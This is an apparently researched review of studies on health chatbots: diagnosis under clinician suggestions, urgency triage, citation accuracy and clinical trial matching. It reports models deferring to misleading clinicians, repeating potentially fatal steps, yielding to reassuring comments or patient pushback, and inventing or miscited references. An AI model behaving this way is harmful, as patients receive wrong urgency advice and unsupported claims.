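In the most detailed experiment on this, the suggestions came from doctors. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (Lopez, Everett and colleagues, 2026) used 61 difficult cases published in the New England Journal of Medicine. The researchers tested eight models with different amounts of reasoning, 21 versions in total. Each version diagnosed a case alone, then received the same case with a clinician's list of possible diagnoses and next steps, and an instruction to do its own analysis.

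When the clinician's list left out the correct diagnosis, the models' lists included it 5.4 percentage points less often on average. The drop varied widely between models.

| Model | Change in how often the correct diagnosis was listed, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −29.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −17.2 |
| Qwen3, without reasoning | −11.7 |
| Qwen3, with reasoning | −3.9 |
| GPT-5, without reasoning | −10.4 |
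| GPT-5, with reasoning | −1.7 to −4.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −1.6 to −4.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, high reasoning | +0.2 |

The problem is not inevitable, and reasoning before answering helped some models a lot. Agreeing with the clinician can also be useful. When the clinician's list contained the correct diagnosis, the models included it 20.4 points more often, although some of that gain must come from copying the list.

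The misleading clinicians also recommended harmful next steps, and the models often repeated them. On average, the models repeated about a third of the steps in the most serious category, which could lead to a patient's death. Running each case 20 times and keeping only the steps that appeared in more than half of the answers reduced this to about 5%, but a chatbot user normally sees only one answer.

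Lopez and colleagues also found a simpler remedy, which was to tell the model that the clinician was unsure. In tests with GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, this restored the accuracy lost to misleading suggestions and kept the benefit of good ones. A patient could write "I wondered about my thyroid, but I'm not sure", or leave the theory out until the chatbot has given its own list of possible diagnoses.

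The numbers may not carry over to patients. A patient's theory is usually shorter and less expert than a clinician's list, and it may influence a model less. But a patient is also less likely to notice when the chatbot has merely repeated their own idea. The models in this experiment are also older than those behind today's products. Suggestions can also come from relatives. Pulse Today describes a test of ChatGPT's advice on urgency in which researchers added family members' comments to some cases.

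A chatbot connected to the user's medical record could correct a wrong theory, for example by telling the user that last month's thyroid test was normal. But medical notes also contain many clinicians' theories, including some that the clinician later dropped, and these resemble the lists in Lopez and colleagues' experiment more closely than a patient's guess does. A model that does not repeat the user's suggestion might still repeat one from an old note. The experiment did not vary what was in the patient's record, so it is unknown whether records reduce or increase this error overall.

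### Old conditions and incidental findings

The man with chest discomfort got a bad answer because the chatbot gave too much weight to his old reflux. Incidental findings, which a test reveals by chance, can cause the same error. For example, a scan for something else might show gallstones. Many people have gallstones that never cause symptoms, but once they are in the record, a chatbot could easily blame them for the next stomach pain.

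Ignoring the patient's history is also dangerous. A person who has had a blood clot, for example, is more likely than other people to have another. But it is hard to judge how much weight to give each old entry, and records rarely include that information.

There is some evidence that models get this wrong. In Google's study of medical records, the answer on skin redness covered only causes suggested by the patient's summary. Liu and colleagues found that an unsupported diagnosis in a record can carry over into later summaries. But neither study measured how often an old or irrelevant entry pushed the correct diagnosis down the list.

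Connecting a record seems more likely to increase this error than the other two. Without the record, the chatbot knows about the reflux or the gallstones only if the user mentions them. But the record might also include a later scan that rules out the old problem, or a family history of heart disease that moves angina to the top of the list. Brodeur and colleagues expect that AMIE would do better with access to records, and the treating clinicians, who had access, generally wrote shorter lists. The expectation is reasonable, but this comparison doesn't confirm it because the clinicians also had other advantages.

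A direct test would give a model the same conversation with no record, with the full record, and with the full record minus the old condition. It would compare each list of suggested diagnoses with the final diagnosis. Neither SymptomAI nor AMIE could provide that comparison, because both worked without the patient's medical record.

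## Judging how urgent a problem is

A man who feels a burning in his chest when he climbs stairs does not need a certain diagnosis right away, as long as the chatbot tells him to see a doctor soon. If it tells him to mention the problem at his next annual checkup, it has under-triaged him, meaning it has advised less urgent care than he needs. If it sends someone with ordinary heartburn to the emergency room, it has over-triaged them.

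Under-triage is usually more harmful than over-triage, because a missed emergency can kill, while an unnecessary visit wastes time and money and causes worry. Suppose that missing an emergency is *k* times as bad as an unnecessary trip to the emergency room, and that a person has an emergency with probability *p*. Sending them is then the better choice whenever *p* is greater than 1/(*k* + 1). If *k* is 99, the threshold is 1%, and 99 in 100 people right at that threshold will not have needed the trip. A tool that never over-triaged anyone would almost certainly miss emergencies.

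Over-triage can still do harm on a large scale by crowding emergency departments, which delays care for everyone in them. *CARE-Bench* (Hua, Na and Ayubcha, 2026) also cites research on hospital software showing that staff override many alerts because so few are useful. Patients may similarly start to ignore a chatbot's warnings after it has repeatedly sent them to the hospital unnecessarily.

Professionals also tend to err on the side of caution. Zhu, Shi and Zhou (2026), in *ELICITED*, cite a study of more than five million emergency department visits in which 32.2% of patients were given the wrong urgency level, but only 3.3% were given one that was too low.

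### The test of ChatGPT Health

The best-known test of a chatbot's advice on urgency ran from 9 to 11 January 2026, days after OpenAI announced ChatGPT Health. For *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) wrote 60 vignettes, two versions each of 30 medical scenarios. One version gave only symptoms and history, and the other added findings such as lab results and vital signs (heart rate, blood pressure and so on).

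The team collected 960 answers by running each vignette in 16 variants, varying the patient's race and sex, whether someone had commented on the symptoms, and whether there was an obstacle to care such as poor insurance. Three physicians had set the correct level of urgency from clinical guidelines. The results given here are for the half of the vignettes where the physicians accepted only one level.

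| Correct advice | Vignettes | Answers | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor at home | 8 | 128 | 35.2% |
| See a doctor within weeks | 8 | 128 | 93.0% |
| See a doctor within 24–48 hours | 10 | 160 | 76.9% |
| Go to the emergency department now | 4 | 64 | 48.4% |

When the patient only needed to stay home, ChatGPT Health recommended seeing a doctor 64.8% of the time, though it never sent these patients to the emergency department. In 51.6% of its answers about emergencies, it advised seeing a doctor within 24–48 hours.

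For the other half of the vignettes, the physicians accepted either of two neighboring levels of urgency, and only 3 of the chatbot's 480 answers were less urgent than both. But when the physicians accepted either the emergency department or a doctor's visit within 24–48 hours, the chatbot chose the doctor's visit 73% of the time.

Race, sex and obstacles to care had no significant effect. However, the study was too small to rule out an effect of race. Its data were consistent with an under-triage rate for Black patients anywhere from 8 points lower to 14 points higher than the rate for white patients.

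Ramaswamy and colleagues suspect that the chatbot did worst at the two extremes because such cases are rare in its training data. A reviewer made a similar point in the journal's *Peer Review File*, but the study did not test the idea.

### What the 52% consists of

The 51.6% figure stands for 33 of 64 answers, all about either an asthma attack or diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood of people who lack insulin. The team separately tested four textbook emergencies: stroke, meningitis, a severe allergic reaction and a tear in the body's main artery. News coverage applied the 51.6% to emergencies in general, as in Medical Economics' *ChatGPT Health missed half of medical emergencies in first independent safety test* (2026).

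| Answers that under-triaged the patient | Symptoms only | With test results and vital signs |
|---|---|---|
| Asthma attack | 15 of 16 | 13 of 16 |
| Diabetic ketoacidosis | 0 of 16 | 5 of 16 |
| Four textbook emergencies | 0 of 64 | 0 of 64 |

Asthma accounts for 28 of the 33 errors. Without the asthma cases, the error rate would be 5 of 32, or 16%. With the asthma cases kept and the textbook emergencies added, it would be 33 of 192, or 17%. The rate depends on which emergencies the researchers chose, so none of these figures estimates how often ChatGPT Health misses its users' actual emergencies. Testing 16 variants of one vignette is also closer to asking about one patient 16 times than to asking about 16 patients.

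The asthma result is still worrying because it was so consistent. The patient, a 36-year-old man, was wheezing and had used his rescue inhaler four times without relief. In the version with test results, his carbon dioxide was slightly high. People breathe fast during an asthma attack, which normally lowers carbon dioxide, so a raised level can mean the patient is tiring. The chatbot called it "an early sign you're not ventilating well" and then played it down, partly because he could still speak in full sentences.

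In Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026), Ramaswamy says the tool struggled when the danger was not immediately obvious. A description of one moment is enough to recognize a stroke, but the danger of an asthma attack depends on how it progresses. This explanation is plausible, but two conditions are too few to confirm it.

### What test results and vital signs changed

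On the vignettes with one correct urgency level, adding test results and vital signs raised accuracy from 54.6% to 77.9%. Most of the gain came from mild cases. Among patients who could stay home, over-triage fell from 95.3% to 34.4%. When the message listed only a man's sore throat symptoms, the chatbot sent him to a doctor in 13 of 16 answers, mainly to check for strep. When the message included a negative strep test and a normal white blood cell count, it told him to stay home every time.

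The same information did not help in emergencies, where under-triage rose from 46.9% to 56.2%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In the ketoacidosis case, the chatbot made all five errors when it had the lab results. In some of its explanations, it described normal potassium and creatinine as reassuring, although the other results showed ketoacidosis.

Ramaswamy and colleagues tested ChatGPT Health by putting each invented case into a single message in a new conversation. Their methods describe no connected records or devices, though the ability to connect them is what sets ChatGPT Health apart from ordinary ChatGPT. The study is therefore not evidence about how it performs with connected records.

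The difference matters because the test results in the vignettes were recent and came from the current illness. A normal white blood cell count from March doesn't show how serious a sore throat in November is, but a model that misread the date could treat the count as a new result and rate the sore throat as less urgent.

### Suicide-crisis messages

When ChatGPT Health detects a risk of suicide, it is supposed to show a banner that links to the 988 Suicide and Crisis Lifeline. One vignette described a 27-year-old who had thought about taking an overdose. The banner appeared in 16 of 16 answers when the message described only the symptoms, but in 0 of 16 when it also included normal blood test results, which had no bearing on the danger.

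Both times, the written advice was to see someone within 24–48 hours, which the physicians accepted. Only the banner changed, so the software that triggers it may work separately from the model's judgment of urgency. The study can't show what made the difference, because the two versions differed slightly in their standard wording as well as in the blood tests.

The team then tested more cases, for a total of seven scenarios in two versions each. The banner appeared for only 4 of the 14 vignettes. It was more reliable for people who had not thought of a method than for those who had, even though the second group is at greater risk. This part of the study is more convincing than the 52% figure because checking whether a banner appeared doesn't require interpreting the chatbot's answer.

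Later tests of other chatbots suggest that they recognize psychiatric emergencies better than they respond to them. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots*, Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues (2026) tested chatbots on 112 psychiatric vignettes. The chatbots under-triaged 23 of 415 emergencies (5.5%). In all 23 cases, they advised an assessment within 24–48 hours and expressed high confidence in that answer. Of all the errors in the test, 97% overstated the urgency.

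These chatbots were told that the task was psychiatric triage, which may have made them more likely to rate a case as urgent. The correct answers were also less certain than the percentages make them seem, since two clinicians rating the same vignette agreed only 63% of the time on average.

*Large language models for late-life depression* examined the chatbots' written answers. Of 30 answers that called for a crisis response, ChatGPT gave a complete response in 12, Gemini in 8 and the Chinese chatbot Doubao in 4. Incomplete responses may still have contained useful advice.

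### Letters and free text

Ramaswamy and colleagues restricted how ChatGPT Health could answer. In each message, they told it to choose one of four letters, use only the information given, state its confidence, and choose even if it would normally ask a question first. OpenAI spokesperson Brianna Bower told Healthcare Brew (2026) that the study was "a misleading reflection of its performance in real-world scenarios". The researchers expected ChatGPT Health to do worse, if anything, in real use, because patients describe their symptoms less clearly than physicians do.

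The most detailed reply, *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues, 2026), reports two studies whose results support different conclusions.

In the first, they tested five models on 17 scenarios of their own. The models did somewhat better with ordinary patient messages and free answers (70.1% correct) than with exam-style instructions (63.6%). They then ran each model 25 times on an asthma attack, changing only the form of the answer. When the models had to answer with a letter, Gemini 3.1 Pro never chose emergency care, GPT-5.2 chose it in 4 of 25 runs and Gemini 3 Flash in 6. In free text, all three recommended emergency care every time. Two Claude models got it right in both formats.

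This shows that requiring a model to answer with a letter can produce a failure that would not occur if it answered in its own words. That is not enough to conclude that requiring a letter caused ChatGPT Health's failure, because the asthma case was a different one and ChatGPT Health was not among the models tested.

The second study followed the original more closely. The team gave six models all 60 of Ramaswamy and colleagues' vignettes, without the variants in race, sex, comments and obstacles. They used both the original wording and a version rewritten as a patient might put it, and asked the models to answer with either a single letter or free text. Two AI models then converted the free-text answers to the four-level scale.

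| Wording and form of answer | Correct, all 60 vignettes | Under-triage, the four emergency vignettes |
|---|---|---|
| Original wording, letter | 81.8% | 16.7% |
| Original wording, free text | 80.6% | 35.4% |
| Patient's wording, letter | 84.4% | 20.8% |
| Patient's wording, free text | 78.7% | 50.0% |

Here the most natural format did slightly worse than the original one overall, and much worse on emergencies. The first version of the paper reported only the first study and attributed the problem to the format, "not model capability". The latest version has "not only model capability" instead, and the team now says that natural conversation does not fix triage in general, as it had earlier claimed.

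The 50% is less alarming than it looks. The AI judges scored every one of those errors as "see a doctor within 24–48 hours", but the answers typically advised same-day care. For ketoacidosis without lab results, the advice was to check glucose and ketones now, and to go to the emergency department if the levels were high or the patient couldn't check. The scale has no level for "today", so the judges chose the nearest one. In about 60% of all the free-text answers, the advice depended on information like this, which a real patient could have supplied in one more message.

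A physician on the team reviewed a sample of the harder answers and rated 20 of 23 as safe. The same physician did not think the asthma patient clearly needed an emergency department. This is one opinion against three, and the original three were supported by guidelines, but it means that some of the measured error is disagreement among doctors.

Fraile Navarro and colleagues also point out that ChatGPT Health under-triaged only one of the four emergency vignettes (25%) in their standard versions. This comparison makes ChatGPT Health look more accurate than it was, because it got the asthma case without test results wrong in 15 of 16 variants, and the standard version was the one it got right.

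Ramaswamy and colleagues have good evidence that in January 2026 ChatGPT Health repeatedly chose too low a level of urgency for one kind of asthma attack, at least when it had to pick a letter, but not that it misses half of emergencies. Fraile Navarro and colleagues show that the same cases and models can produce a rate of 17% or 50% depending on the format. They did not test ChatGPT Health, which was unavailable in Australia, so they can't show that it was safe. They acknowledge that their design can't fully separate a change in the advice from a change in how it was scored.

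Instructions can matter as much as format. When the team told the models to reason like an experienced clinician and separate how serious a problem is from how soon the patient must be seen, GPT-5.3 Instant got its best score, 90.0%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro got its worst, 66.7%. Each figure comes from a single run.

### Reassurance from friends and relatives

People often ask someone close to them before they ask a chatbot, and they may tell the chatbot what that person said. In half of Ramaswamy and colleagues' variants, the patient added a comment such as "My friend said it's nothing serious". For the vignettes with two acceptable levels, the share of answers that shifted to a different level rose from 3.3% without such a comment to 13.3% with one.

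The study reports this as an odds ratio of 11.7, which looks larger than a fourfold rise because the statistical model compares each vignette with itself. The study also says most of the shifts were toward less urgent care, but the count was 21 of 40. Some comments raised a false alarm instead of offering reassurance. Of the 32 shifts that followed a comment, 30 stayed within the range the physicians accepted. Comments had no significant effect in vignettes with one correct level of urgency.

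Other models can be more easily swayed by a comment. Fraile Navarro and colleagues gave two models all 16 variants of the ketoacidosis case without lab results. Claude Opus 4.6 recommended emergency care in all 8 variants without a comment but in only 1 of the 8 with one. GPT-5.2 recommended it in all 16. These results come from a single case, though one that was clearly an emergency.

A chatbot can also withdraw correct emergency advice when the patient pushes back. *SIM-UT* (2026) describes simulated conversations with three health chatbots in South Africa, Kenya and India. The chatbots correctly recognized emergencies but withdrew their advice later in the conversation. A test with only one message can't detect this error, and users might even rate the chatbot higher for it, since people like to hear that they don't need the hospital. The developers fixed the problem before releasing the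 revised safety software or expanding the services already in use.

### Tests of newer models

ChatGPT Health ran on a version of GPT-5 mini when Ramaswamy and colleagues tested it. Later tests cover stronger models, and several of these tests score free text.

*Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* (Xiao, Liao and colleagues, 2026) is the study closest to the disputed asthma case. In July 2026, the researchers asked three chatbots 150 questions about breathing problems, and respiratory physicians scored the answers without knowing which chatbot had written them. Of the 50 questions that called for immediate emergency care, ChatGPT-5.5 underestimated the urgency of 8%, Gemini 3.5 Flash 16% and Grok 4.1 22%.

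These rates are well below 52%, but the cases were different, and 8% of 50 questions is only four. When the researchers repeated the questions about ten days later, ChatGPT gave clinically consistent answers 94% of the time and Grok 85%.

Unlike the other studies, Hua and colleagues tested whether a model asks for more information when it has too little. They built 500 cases in which the patient reveals facts in stages. At each stage, the right response is to ask for more information, advise self-care, recommend a doctor, or recommend urgent care. They count same-day care as urgent, which avoids the dispute over how to classify "today".

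They scored 11 models on 269 of these stages. When the right response was to ask a question first, the models did so only 19.0% of the time. A short instruction to be brief, safe and action-oriented raised this to 33.5%. This table shows how four of the models did with that instruction.

| Model | Urgent cases in which it did not advise urgent care | Cases in which it recommended professional care too soon or needlessly |
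|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 9.8% | 56.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 13.7% | 48.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 23.5% | 35.0% |
| Gemini Pro | 37.3% | 14.6% |

Among these four, the models that missed fewer urgent cases also sent more people to a doctor before they needed one. By the reasoning at the start of this section, GPT-5.5 may have the best balance of the four, even though several models scored higher overall.

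The scoring may also be too strict. When a user wrote only "I feel dizzy. What should I do?", ChatGPT told them to sit down, listed the signs that would mean calling 911, and asked its questions at the end. Hua and colleagues count this answer as confusing because it didn't ask the questions first. But a person having a stroke would be better off seeing the list first. GPT-5.5 also helped write the cases and classified all the answers, although two human reviewers checked a sample and agreed with most of its classifications.

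Chatbots still often fail to recognize mild cases. In *Increasing Large Language Model Accuracy for Care-Seeking Advice*, 88% of the models' errors overstated the urgency, and with an ordinary prompt the models recognized only 13.4% of the cases that patients could treat themselves. A prompt modeled on how experts make decisions raised this to 29.8%. With this prompt, the models missed 2% of emergencies instead of none, though the test included only two emergency cases.

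The study that comes closest to testing a connected chatbot is of Verily's Personal Health Assistant, which is designed to fetch a patient's records and then ask about symptoms. *Patient-Facing AI System for Symptom Guidance Using Simulated Encounters and Physician Review* (Patwardhan, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports a test on 772 invented patients. Instead of fetching records, the assistant received prepared fields with each patient's conditions, allergies, recent lab results and recent visits. It then talked to a simulated patient, and a panel of physicians decided what the right advice was.

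Verily's assistant exceeded two of the three limits the company had set in advance. It under-triaged 6.9% of urgent cases (the limit was 5%) and told 18.4% of patients who needed a routine appointment to look after themselves (the limit was 15%). It over-triaged only 11.0%, far below the limit of 30%, so the company presumably has room to make it more cautious. The study didn't run the same cases without the medical history, so it can't show whether the history helped. Verily deserves credit for publishing these results about its own product.

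An LLM did less well on real emergency records, though the task was different. In *Beyond Acuity Accuracy*, Heerschap, Foote and colleagues (2026) had it sort 10,030 emergency department cases into five levels of urgency. It matched the recorded level in 57.5% of cases and chose a less urgent one in 13.1%. Among the most urgent patients, it rated 67.1% too low, nearly always by one level. That error could mean a dangerous wait for someone already in the hospital, but it would often make no difference to someone at home, because the top two levels both mean going to the emergency department. Adding fixed rules to the model raised the overall share of cases rated too low to 29.8%.

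A model that judges urgency well doesn't necessarily question patients well. Zhu and colleagues turned 4,041 emergency records into conversations with simulated patients. Claude Fable 5 was best at predicting the recorded urgency from a finished conversation. When the models had to ask the questions themselves, Claude Fable 5 drew out 63.9% of the facts the patient could have given in ten rounds, compared with 68.0% for GLM-4.7-Flash, an open model.

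### Triage tools in ordinary clinics

All of these tests use invented patients, simulated conversations or old records. In *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care*, Alamoudi, Gai and colleagues (2026) looked for studies published from 2015 to November 2025 in which real patients used automated triage tools in primary care. They found four, all of which tested older tools that follow fixed rules, not LLMs.

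Under-triage ranged from 2% to 17.2% and over-triage from 8% to 29%. These figures can't be compared with each other or used as a benchmark for chatbots, because the studies defined the errors differently. The 2% figure, for instance, includes only missed urgent cases that could have led to harm. One study recruited 4,456 people but compared the tool's advice with a nurse's for only 126 of them.

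No study reported a serious injury or death caused by the tools, but none systematically looked for one. The researchers in Finland came closest. They reviewed 21 critical cases individually and found no patient whose safety had been compromised. None of the four studies followed patients over time to see what happened after a tool recommended waiting.

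## Finding studies and clinical trials for a patient

People with a serious illness often want to know what research says about cases like theirs, and whether they could join a clinical trial, a study that tests a treatment on volunteers. A chatbot that can read their records could help with both. It has to find relevant papers and report them correctly, and compare the patient with each trial's eligibility criteria, the conditions a person must meet to join.

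Suppose a 64-year-old man whose lung cancer has spread asks a chatbot about research on new treatments. The chatbot could cite a paper that doesn't exist, or cite a real paper for a claim that isn't in it. It could also correctly report that a drug shrinks tumors with a mutation called KRAS G12C, when his record doesn't show whether his tumor has it. *When fluency outpaces provenance* separates these problems in much the same way, and notes that a list of sources often lets readers check only whether the sources exist.

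### Invented references

An LLM that doesn't look anything up writes references the way it writes other text, by predicting plausible words, so a false reference can be hard to recognize. *Hallucination Rate of Peer-Reviewed Citations Generated by Large Language Models* found that many invented references had believable authors, well-known journals, and consistent volume and page numbers.

For their *Comparative Evaluation*, Uçar, Bostan and colleagues (2026) asked the free versions of three chatbots 20 questions about rosacea, a skin disease, in December 2025, with web search off. After each answer, they asked for its sources. They report that the share of invented references for individual questions ranged from 18% to 50% for ChatGPT-5.2 and from 10% to 58% for DeepSeek-V3.2. The method invited errors because the chatbots had to name sources for answers they had already written without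 any.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave no specific references for 14 of the 20 questions, and only one of its other six answers included an invented reference. But a dermatologist rated its answers somewhat less accurate than those of the other two chatbots, so a chatbot that invents fewer references doesn't necessarily give better medical information.

Sidhu, Selvamogan and Boddy (2026), in *Trust, truth and transparency*, asked nine chatbots six questions that a surgery patient might ask. Five chatbots invented no references. Counting irrelevant references as invented, the share of invented references was 2% for ChatGPT-5, 10% and 25% for two versions of DeepSeek, and 34% for Grok 3. These four were the only chatbots that never gave references unless asked. They may have been answering without a web search, though the study did not test this.

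Chatbots can still give wrong references when web search is available. *Evaluating the Citation Accuracy of ChatGPT-5* (Bernstein, Bol and colleagues, 2026) tested ChatGPT on requests for references about bone and joint treatments, letting it decide whether to search. Of the 2,736 references it gave, 7% were invented and only 49% were correct in every detail. The most common error was in the PubMed number, which identifies a paper in the main US database of medical research, so a patient who looks up that number may find a different study.

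Asking for fewer references may help prevent invented ones. In *Comparative evaluation of artificial intelligence–assisted literature search tools*, which tested tools on heart disease, no tool invented a reference when the researchers asked for ten or fewer. When they asked for longer lists, ChatGPT-5 invented 17% of its references, all of them after the eleventh on a list.

### Real papers that don't support the claim

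AI agents that can search medical databases rarely invent references, but they often cite real papers that don't support their claims. *OpenBioRQ* (Jeong, 2026) checked 4,863 citations in agents' answers to unsolved biomedical questions. Fewer than 1% did not lead to a source. Of the rest, about 16% led to a paper that did not support the claim, according to one AI judge, or 11% according to another. In one case, an agent gave a roughly correct figure for the effectiveness of a COVID-19 vaccine but cited an eye study that never mentions a vaccine.

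No medical experts checked those judgments, and patients ask different questions. Still, Jeong suggests that this error may be more dangerous than an invented reference. That is plausible, because a working link makes the claim look verified.

Patients can encounter the same error in an ordinary web search. For *Does the Citation Matter?*, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) put 3,611 HealthBench questions to Google in September 2026 and examined its AI Overviews, the summaries that Gemini writes above the search results. Using an automatic classifier and correcting for its known errors, they estimate that the cited pages supported only 57% of the statements that cited them. One overview included advice for a parent to keep a child awake after a bump on the head, but none of its cited pages gave that advice.

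Overviews were also more likely to have no sources for high-risk questions (18%) than for low-risk ones (6%). Their accuracy was unrelated to how well their sources supported them. This is possible because a statement can repeat a source's mistake, or be true but cite the wrong source.

*Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026) cites research that may help explain the wrong citations. In a model that looks up documents before answering, attaching a citation was separable from drawing the statement from the cited passage.

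Developers can make a model quote its sources word for word, which makes errors easier to find but doesn't prevent them. In *Verifiable by Construction* (2026), quotations fully supported between 34% and 79% of the clinical claims they accompanied, depending on the model. Quotations rarely gave no support. More often, they supported only part of the claim, for example when the model had added a detail.

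*Evidotes* (2026) describes a tool with a narrower purpose, which is to find evidence for people reading other patients' health posts. On a similar test, 601 of its 621 quotations were faithful to their sources, and a doctor who reviewed 50 of its claims found that the quoted source directly supported 43.

None of these tests measured how often a chatbot applies a true finding to a patient it doesn't fit. To avoid that error, a chatbot has to compare the patient with the people in the study by age, earlier treatments and, for many cancers, the tumor's mutations. A connected medical record could help, provided the chatbot flags any of these facts that are missing. Matching a patient to a clinical trial requires a similar comparison, but the trial's criteria are written out, so researchers can count the errors.

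### Matching a patient to a trial

Matching software first searches a registry, usually ClinicalTrials.gov in the United States. It then splits each trial's eligibility criteria into separate conditions and checks each condition against the patient's record, marking it as met, unmet or unknown. It combines these results into a score for each trial and ranks the trials by score.

Researchers at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) introduced TrialGPT, an early LLM system for matching patients to clinical trials, in 2024. It uses an LLM to write up to 32 search terms from a description of the patient, then looks for trials that contain those terms or have a similar meaning. According to *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment*, this step found more than 90% of the relevant trials while keeping less than 6% of the collection. For each eligibility criterion, TrialGPT then picks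 out the relevant sentences about the patient and explains its decision on whether the patient meets it.

Suppose a trial is testing a new drug for tumors with the KRAS G12C mutation, and the man with lung cancer asks the chatbot about it. The chatbot reads his recent test results and current medication list.

| Condition for joining | What the chatbot finds | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Lung cancer that has spread | A scan from October shows this | Met |
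| At least one earlier treatment | He has had chemotherapy | Met |
| The tumor has the KRAS G12C mutation | No gene test | Unknown |
| No earlier drug that targets this mutation | No such drug on the medication list | Met |
| No chemotherapy in the past 21 days | Last dose 12 days ago | Unmet |

The trial looks promising because he meets three of the five conditions and his recent chemotherapy rules him out only for now. If he has no more doses, he will meet the chemotherapy condition in a little over a week, and a good answer would include the date.

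The missing gene test is a bigger obstacle. Most lung cancers don't have this mutation, so a test would probably exclude him. The chatbot would give him false hope if it assumed he had the mutation, but could hide a trial that suits him if it assumed he didn't.

The fourth result is wrong. Two years ago another hospital gave him sotorasib, a drug that targets KRAS G12C, and stopped it after a month because of side effects. An old letter in his notes mentions this, but his list of current medications does not. His earlier treatment permanently excludes him from the trial. It also suggests that his tumor does have the mutation, because doctors normally prescribe sotorasib only to people whose tumors have tested positive for it.

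Software can also wrongly exclude a patient by reading a criterion too literally. In *Towards AI-Assisted Clinical Trial Matching*, Fang, Jin and colleagues (2026) describe a patient whom their system rejected for a trial of first treatments because the record showed earlier chemotherapy. Doctors had given that chemotherapy after mistaking the patient's lung tumors for the spread of another cancer. The clinicians reviewing the case recognized that the lung cancer was effectively untreated and kept the trial as an option.

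### How accurate the matching is

The original TrialGPT judged 87.3% of individual criteria correctly in tests with invented patients, but a trial can have dozens of criteria. If its errors were independent, it would judge all *n* criteria correctly with probability 0.873*ⁿ*, which is about 26% for 10 criteria and 7% for 20. However, errors are unlikely to be independent, and many don't change the final decision. For example, a mistake about a patient's kidney function makes no difference if the patient has the wrong type of cancer for the trial.

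Accuracy also varies with the system and the data. *Artificial intelligence in clinical trial participant recruitment and retention* found accuracies from 75% to 98% across studies of patient matching. *Agentic systems in computational pathology* cites a system with 63% accuracy per criterion. *A systematic review of trial-matching pipelines using large language models* (Morrison and Sushil, 2025) examined 31 studies, 16 of which used only synthetic data.

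Two studies of pancreatic cancer used real patients' cases. In *AI-Driven Patient Screening for Clinical Trials in Pancreatic Cancer*, three models assessed whether the patient was eligible for the trial in 341 patient-trial pairs. They correctly identified 83% to 92% of the pairs in which the patient was eligible, and their answers differed from human reviewers' more often when a criterion was long. Mistral 7B, a small open model, scored highest, ahead of GPT-4.5 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. This score alone can't show which model was best, because a model that called every patient eligible would score 100%.

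The other study reports both kinds of error, but for only one patient. In *Assessment of Zero-Shot Large Language Model (LLM) Assisted Clinical Trial Matching Processes*, Weng, Yalamaddi and colleagues (2026) compared an LLM's choices with a search by two of the researchers. The LLM found 81% of the trials the researchers considered suitable, and 87% of its suggestions were on their list. They judged that better instructions and access to more information could prevent about 73% of the errors.

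Fang and colleagues' TrialGPT 2.0 is the NIH's successor to TrialGPT. It gives each trial one overall assessment instead of scoring every criterion separately. If the record lacks a fact that staff could easily obtain later, the system lowers its confidence but doesn't reject the patient. In one test, clinicians at the National Cancer Institute reviewed nine trials for each of 100 patients.

| Clinicians' consensus | Patient-trial pairs | TrialGPT 2.0 agreed |
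|---|---|---|
| Eligible | 118 | 87% |
| Not eligible, but this could change | 59 | 46% |
| Definitely ineligible | 723 | 93% |

Overall, TrialGPT 2.0 agreed with the consensus on 89% of the pairs. Clinicians working without the software agreed with it on 94%, and calling every patient ineligible would have agreed on 80%. TrialGPT 2.0 did worst on the middle group, which includes patients who lack a test result or whose situation may change. The man with lung cancer would have been in this group if he had never taken sotorasib.

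In another test, with 188 patients from four other programs, clinicians recommended at least one of the system's top ten trials for 91% of patients. They reviewed only trials the system had rated highly, so this figure doesn't measure how many suitable trials the system missed.

General chatbots did less well on a related task. NIH investigators wrote 126 vignettes, each about a patient who suited one particular trial. TrialGPT 2.0 included the intended trial in its first ten suggestions 70% of the time, compared with 43% for ChatGPT-5.5 Thinking and 21% for Gemini 3.5 Flash, averaged across the NIH institutes that contributed cases. The comparison was uneven because TrialGPT 2.0 received the list of 1,373 trials, while the chatbots had to search the NIH's website themselves. However, patients who use a chatbot don't have a prepared list either. When a system missed the intended trial, its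 other suggestions may still have been useful, because a patient may suit several trials.

### Eligible is not the same as suitable

From February to July 2026, a group of cancer specialists in Chicago used TrialGPT 2.0 alongside their usual search for 27 patients. They chose 54 trials to recommend, 37 of which only the software had found. In 10 cases, the software found a trial they recommended when the usual search had found none.

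This is good evidence that TrialGPT 2.0 helps specialists, but the suggestions they discarded matter just as much for patients. The specialists judged the patient ineligible for only 12 of the 339 trials it suggested, but they recommended only 45. The patient was apparently eligible for the other 282, but the specialists did not choose them, for example because standard treatment was preferable or the patient was too frail for an intensive treatment. On average, each patient would have received a list of about 13 trials, of which the specialists recommended fewer than two.

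A patient with the same list but no specialist would have to make that choice alone. Even a chatbot that checked every eligibility criterion correctly could suggest a trial that is worse for the patient than ordinary care.

### Closed sites and outdated entries

A trial may also have stopped accepting patients. Large trials run at many hospitals, which open and close recruitment at different times. In 2019, *Conceptual Framework to Support Clinical Trial Optimization and End-to-End Enrollment Workflow* reported that a change at one site could take about five months to appear in public registries. Trials may recruit several groups of patients separately, and one group can be full while the trial is still open.

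Some entries go without updates for much longer. *The scientific chaos phase of the great pandemic* followed 490 COVID-19 trials and found that about two-thirds had out-of-date entries in August 2022. Researchers had started those trials in a hurry, so the rate may be unusually high. But the problem is older than the pandemic. In 2014, *ClinicalTrials.gov as a Data Source for Semi-Automated Point-Of-Care Trial Eligibility Screening* found that 14% to 46% of trials listed as open had a completion date in the past, depending on the disease or drug.

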